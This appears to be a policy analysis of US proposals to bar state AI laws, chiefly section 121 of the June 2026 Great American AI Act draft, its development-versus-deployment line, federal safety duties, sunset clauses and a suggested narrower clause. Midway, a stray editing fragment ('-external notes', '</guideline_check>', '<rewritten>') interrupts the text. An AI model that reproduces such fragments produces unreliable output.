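The reopener for the lifting robot lets a regulator act in the middle of a term. Since 2025, members of the US Congress have proposed clauses that would instead stop all fifty states from making or enforcing certain AI laws for a period of years. None has become law. The June 2026 version has the most detailed text, and every drafting decision discussed so far applies to it.

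### From ten years to three

The 2025 proposal was a ten-year moratorium in a budget bill. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a Future of Privacy Forum analysis, it would have broadly stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. A compromise shortened the moratorium to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

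President Trump then acted without Congress. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026) describes an order of 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some federal broadband money. But a president can't cancel a state law by order, and an agency can override one only with powers that Congress has given it. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt since then to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

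Two members of the House offered a compromise on 4 June 2026. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had wanted more oversight of AI companies. Their discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), pairs federal safety duties for the largest AI developers with a three-year bar on some state laws.

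### What the clause would stop

Section 121 would forbid states and local governments to "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". "Establish" bars new laws and "continue in effect" suspends existing ones, so the clause is the broadest of the four kinds of exemption. A narrower bar would let states keep their existing laws and forbid only new ones, as Congress's bar on state taxes on internet access did at first.

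There are three exceptions:

- laws of general applicability, and remedies under state common law
- laws on activities "upon or after" a model's deployment, including how firms offer and use it
- powers that the act itself gives to states, such as suing to enforce the federal duties

The sponsors and their critics disagree about which state laws would be barred. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists five. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, identifies more in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026).

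| State law | Trahan's office | Bullock |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models | "Federalized" | Preempted |
| California's AB 2013, on publishing summaries of training data | Preempted | Almost certainly preempted |
| California's SB 942, on marking AI-made images, audio and video | Partly preempted | Not discussed |
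| Texas's TRAIGA, which bans developing AI for certain purposes, such as making child sexual abuse material | Not named | Almost certainly preempted |
| Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions | Not named | Almost certainly preempted |
| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | Not named | Some almost certainly preempted |
| Idaho's law on chatbots and child safety | Not named | Unclear |

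Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* notes that the bill does not distinguish between "federalized" and "preempted" laws. Although "federalized" sounds gentler, states would have to stop enforcing all three frontier laws.

Bullock probably overstates how much of Colorado's law would be lost. The law's main duties, such as notice and human review, concern the use of AI, so a court would probably keep them and strike only the parts aimed at developers.

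Bullock notes that no existing preemption statute contains the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody can be sure how courts would read it. The phrase is narrower than "relating to", which would catch any law that mentions AI, but broader than "expressly regulates" in the federal law on spam email, which makes courts look only at a law's wording. Bullock expects courts to ask what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do.

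States would have a better argument under section 121 than California had, because the draft expressly protects laws on distributing and offering AI products. The exception for laws of "general applicability" is less clear. LawAI (2025), Bullock's institute, found no cases that helped much in determining what similar words would mean for AI, and expected the question to stay open for some years. A three-year bar could expire before the courts settled what it covered.

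### Where development ends and deployment begins

The draft defines development as what a developer does to a model before deploying it, including setting training goals, training, fine-tuning and deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. Deployment means making the model available to use, copy or combine with other software. In the robot example, a state could still require a carer in the room, because that rule concerns use, but it could not regulate how the maker trains the robot's model.

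Other laws are harder to place. Suppose a state forbids companion chatbots to encourage self-harm. If a company can comply by filtering a released chatbot's replies, the law regulates deployment. If filters work badly and only retraining helps, the same law in effect regulates development, and under Bullock's reading a court might strike it down. The state's ability to protect children with such a law would then depend on how well filters work in a given year.

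Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, considers the distinction unworkable. Its paper *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argues that all core safety work happens during development, because companies that only run a model can't change its training data or weights. This goes too far, since those companies can filter replies, check users' ages and refuse risky uses. ARI's stronger point is that if a hiring system discriminates, the evidence may be in training records that only the developer holds. General discrimination law would still apply under the bar, so a court could order a developer to produce records in a lawsuit. But a state could not require every developer to keep those records or to test for bias before release.

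Updates raise the same problem here as they do for existing products. Under section 121, anyone who fine-tunes a model becomes the developer of the fine-tuned version. A hospital that adapts a released model to its own records would be a developer. Each update to a chatbot is arguably also a new model with its own period before release. If so, states could never regulate the retraining that changes how a product behaves.

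The draft is also unclear about models that a company uses only internally. Its general definition of deployment requires making a model available to a third party, but section 121 has its own definition, which doesn't specify who must receive the model. States can regulate internal use only if it counts as deployment. Otherwise, a state couldn't regulate a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview until its developer let outsiders use it.

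### Which federal duties replace the state ones

The federal duties would reach far fewer developers than the bar on state laws. The bar, in Section 121, covers the development of "any" AI model. The duties apply only to developers with more than $50 million in yearly revenue, and only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The audits and published safety plans apply only above $500 million in revenue. A company that trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would have no federal duties under these provisions, and no state could impose its own through a law aimed at development.

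For the largest developers, though, the federal duties are at least as strong as the state ones in most respects. These developers would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, publish reports on new models, and report serious safety incidents. Licensed auditors would check them every six months, which goes beyond the laws in California and New York. Developers would have 15 days to report an incident, as in California, although FPF notes that New York and Illinois allow only 72 hours.

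Bullock makes the best case for these duties. A company can satisfy California's law with a vague safety plan, as he thinks xAI has done, whereas the Commerce Department could set minimum standards. In Illinois, developers will choose and pay their own auditors under loosely worded requirements, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. A federal agency could license auditors and revoke their licences. The draft would also raise the yearly budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that would run the system, from $15 million to $100 million.

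However, section 121 has no delayed start, so the bar would begin before most of the duties. If the draft had become law on 1 January 2027, for example, the bar would have begun that day.

| Latest date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The bar starts. Developers must publish reports on new frontier models |
| 2 June 2027 | CAISI has a director |
| 30 June 2027 | Developers have a channel for reporting safety incidents to CAISI |
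| 1 January 2028 | Large developers publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors. CAISI sends Congress its first recommendations |
| 1 January 2030 | The bar, the safety duties and CAISI itself all end |

California would have to stop enforcing its rules on safety plans a year before the federal ones applied, a gap lasting a third of the bar's term. During the first six months, developers would have no federal channel for most incident reports, though they would have to tell the police within 24 hours of an imminent danger to life. The audit deadline also looks hard to meet. A director appointed in June would have seven months to write licensing rules, take public comments and approve auditors. Large developers could not comply if no auditor had a licence by January 2028.

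The draft would also protect auditors from most lawsuits. If a catastrophe followed from a model that an auditor had checked, victims could sue the auditor only for wilful misconduct, and only over death or serious injury. This limit is in a separate section from the bar and would override state liability law, so the bar's exception for common-law remedies wouldn't preserve victims' other claims.

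### Renewal, expiry and early change

The bar ends after three years unless Congress reauthorises it, with no limit on renewals and no test for granting one. If the chance of each renewal were 0.5, the bar would last six years on average. At 0.8, the figure implied by reviews of state agencies under old sunset laws, it would last 15 years on average. Nobody knows the real chance, but it depends heavily on who would ask for an extension.

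The bar, the safety plans and the audits each have a separate sunset clause, so Congress could renew one and let the others lapse. Developers below the federal thresholds would gain from renewing the bar alone, since they have no federal duties. Large developers might gain too. According to Roll Call, the tech industry group NetChoice broadly supports the draft but objects to its "aggressive auditing regime". Renewing only the bar would give the industry a version of the 2025 moratorium, limited to development, without federal safety plans or audits. A drafter could prevent this by making the bar end automatically whenever the matching federal duty ends.

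If Congress did nothing, developers would face the state laws again, so they would have to lobby to extend the bar. But CAISI would end on the same day, and supporters of federal oversight might accept a longer bar to save it.

The draft has no provision for what happens to suspended state laws when the bar ends. They would probably revive. In the nineteenth century the Supreme Court held that state insolvency laws revived, without being passed again, when Congress repealed the federal bankruptcy act that had displaced them. It is less certain whether a state could pass a new law in 2029 that took effect in 2030, because the draft forbids states to "establish" a law, and passing one may count. If states had to wait until the bar ended to pass new laws, those laws might not take effect for months or years afterward. States would also find it hard to apply new rules on training to models trained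 during the bar, so those models could remain exempt long after it expired.

No provision would reopen the bar early. Auditors would have to tell CAISI within seven days if new abilities made an earlier finding about a model's safety unreliable, which is unusually fast, but neither CAISI nor a state could shorten the bar in response. Bullock also doubts that a developer would have to act on an auditor's recommendations, because the penalties are for failures such as not hiring an auditor. Another clause forbids any government to regulate an activity using certain information about it that companies give CAISI. That clause may cover only voluntary submissions, but a wider reading is possible and would undermine the reports that early action depends on.

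### Testing the case for the bar

Supporters mainly argue that a national market needs one set of rules. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Erin Houchin warns that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would help China. The patchwork argument is weak for the laws that the draft most clearly targets, because only three states have general safety laws for frontier models, and Bullock calls their transparency provisions substantially identical. A developer can meet all three by following the strictest deadline. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also finds signs of a consensus on published safety plans.

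-external notes.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
The patchwork is larger outside frontier models, though still smaller than the slogan suggests. MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025) found that only 26 of the AI laws states enacted in 2025 contained broad mandates for private companies. That count predates the laws of 2026. Even a few differing rules may be hard for a small company to follow, which is a reasonable argument for exempting small companies from some of them, as Trahan's office proposes for training-data summaries, but it doesn't show that states should make no development rules for anyone.

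Supporters also point to the Internet Tax Freedom Act as a model. The Center for American Progress replies that the act covered one well-defined activity, unlike the 2025 moratorium. The 2026 draft is closer to the model, but a tax on internet access is still much easier to recognise than a law on AI development. The precedent is also not reassuring about time limits, because the act's temporary ban became permanent.

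Trahan's office argues that the three-year limit will force Congress to remain engaged. An end date forces some decision, but Congress has often settled for a short extension, as it did for the cyber information-sharing act. The House draft would itself extend that act through fiscal 2035, which suggests that its sponsors don't think frequent deadlines are always useful. A deadline would be more likely to prompt a real decision if Congress had good evidence by then. But CAISI's first report would be due on the same day as the first safety plans, so it would contain almost nothing about how those plans had worked.

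### Testing the case against it

Opponents say three years is a long time in AI. At METR's two estimated rates of progress, the length of tasks models can do would grow about 35-fold or 512-fold in that time. Bullock's main objection holds even if the danger grows far more slowly than task length. He worries less about the laws states have already passed than about those they would pass between 2027 and 2029 in response to risks that are hard to see now. He notes that states have found it much easier to pass AI laws than Congress has, so a framework that is adequate for 2026 could become locked in.

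In the meantime, the federal government could still act quickly against a threat to national security. Bullock describes how on 12 June, eight days after the draft appeared, officials used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. The government used powers designed for other purposes and gave the company little process, which Bullock takes as a reason to pass a federal law. Those powers also do not address local harms, such as a chatbot that endangers children.

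Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reports that state leaders fear losing their power to legislate. The draft would preserve some of their enforcement capacity, because state attorneys general could receive incident reports and audits and sue under the federal law. It would do less to preserve their ability to write rules. California's yearly review of its own definitions would probably stop, and legislative staff would have little reason to keep studying a subject their states could not act on, though how quickly their knowledge would fade is a guess.

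The records on spaceflight and internet taxes give good support to the objection that Congress extends temporary bars. But these are only two cases, and neither bar came with federal duties that industry wanted to escape. A bar that could be extended only together with such duties would have fewer supporters and so be more likely to end.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

On 23 July the draft's sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes as a separate bill drawn from the June draft. According to *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, they narrowed the preemption and strengthened the auditing and reporting rules in response to seven weeks of feedback. Bullock, who had judged the June draft harmful on balance, called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill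 ever introduced". AVERI, a research institute on AI auditing, also praised it but asked that states keep their laws until the federal replacements were ready.

Congress had three major proposals before it by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

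| Proposal | Main feature | Effect on stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | They stay in force |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before a developer releases an advanced model | They stay in force |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for models' unintended actions | They stay in force |

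In this design the federal rules set a minimum that states may exceed. The Clean Air Act takes much the same approach to pollution limits for factories and power plants. Trahan's office had compared the June draft with that act because both share enforcement with the states, but the draft did not let states go beyond the federal rules in this way.

Industry is still trying to override state laws. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that the bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it proved in court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

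None of these proposals is law, so states remain free to legislate. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to persist after the Democrats' midterm gains, but thinks those gains could lead to a federal standard. If so, negotiators may well revive a temporary bar in exchange for Republican votes.

### A narrower clause, and what it costs

A legislature that needs a bar in order to pass federal duties could write it like this:

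> A state may not enforce a law that requires a developer to publish a safety plan, report on a new model, report safety incidents or hire an independent auditor, if a federal rule already in force requires the same thing of that developer for the same risks. All other state laws stand, even if a developer must retrain a model to obey them. States may still pass laws that this bar covers, to take effect when it ends. The bar ends three years after this act becomes law, or earlier for any duty whose federal version lapses or a court blocks. If the federal agency or a licensed auditor reports a catastrophic danger that federal rules do not address, states may act on that danger after 90 days unless a federal rule then covers it. When the bar ends, suspended state laws apply again to everything developers do from that day, including with models they have already released. Nine months before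 the bar ends, the agency shall publish a report on how well the federal rules have worked.

Under this clause, California could keep enforcing its rule on safety plans until the federal one took effect, and every developer would be subject to at least one of them. Courts would compare a state duty with a federal one, which is easier than deciding where development ends. Congress could still renew the bar, but the bar would have no effect unless Congress also renewed the federal duties.

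Developers would pay for most of these changes. A large developer would follow state rules for up to a year and then switch, which should be cheap because the duties are similar. Small developers would lose the relief from California's training-data law. States could still pass differing laws on child safety or discrimination that require retraining, and this would be the largest cost. A developer would then have to train one model to meet the strictest law, maintain several versions, or withdraw from some states.

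The 90-day provision would weaken the certainty the bar is meant to provide, because an agency can rarely finish an ordinary rule within 90 days. Congress could let the agency issue emergency rules, but developers might like that even less. Auditors who depend on developers for work may also hesitate to report a danger, so the agency would need to protect them from losing contracts for doing so.

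A bar this narrow might also lose the support of Obernolte's side, which accepted federal audits in exchange for a broad one. If the bill then failed, the country would keep its state laws but go without licensed auditors and a well-funded federal agency. A legislator who thinks those are urgent could reasonably accept a somewhat broader bar, but should insist that it start no earlier than the federal duties and end no later than they do.
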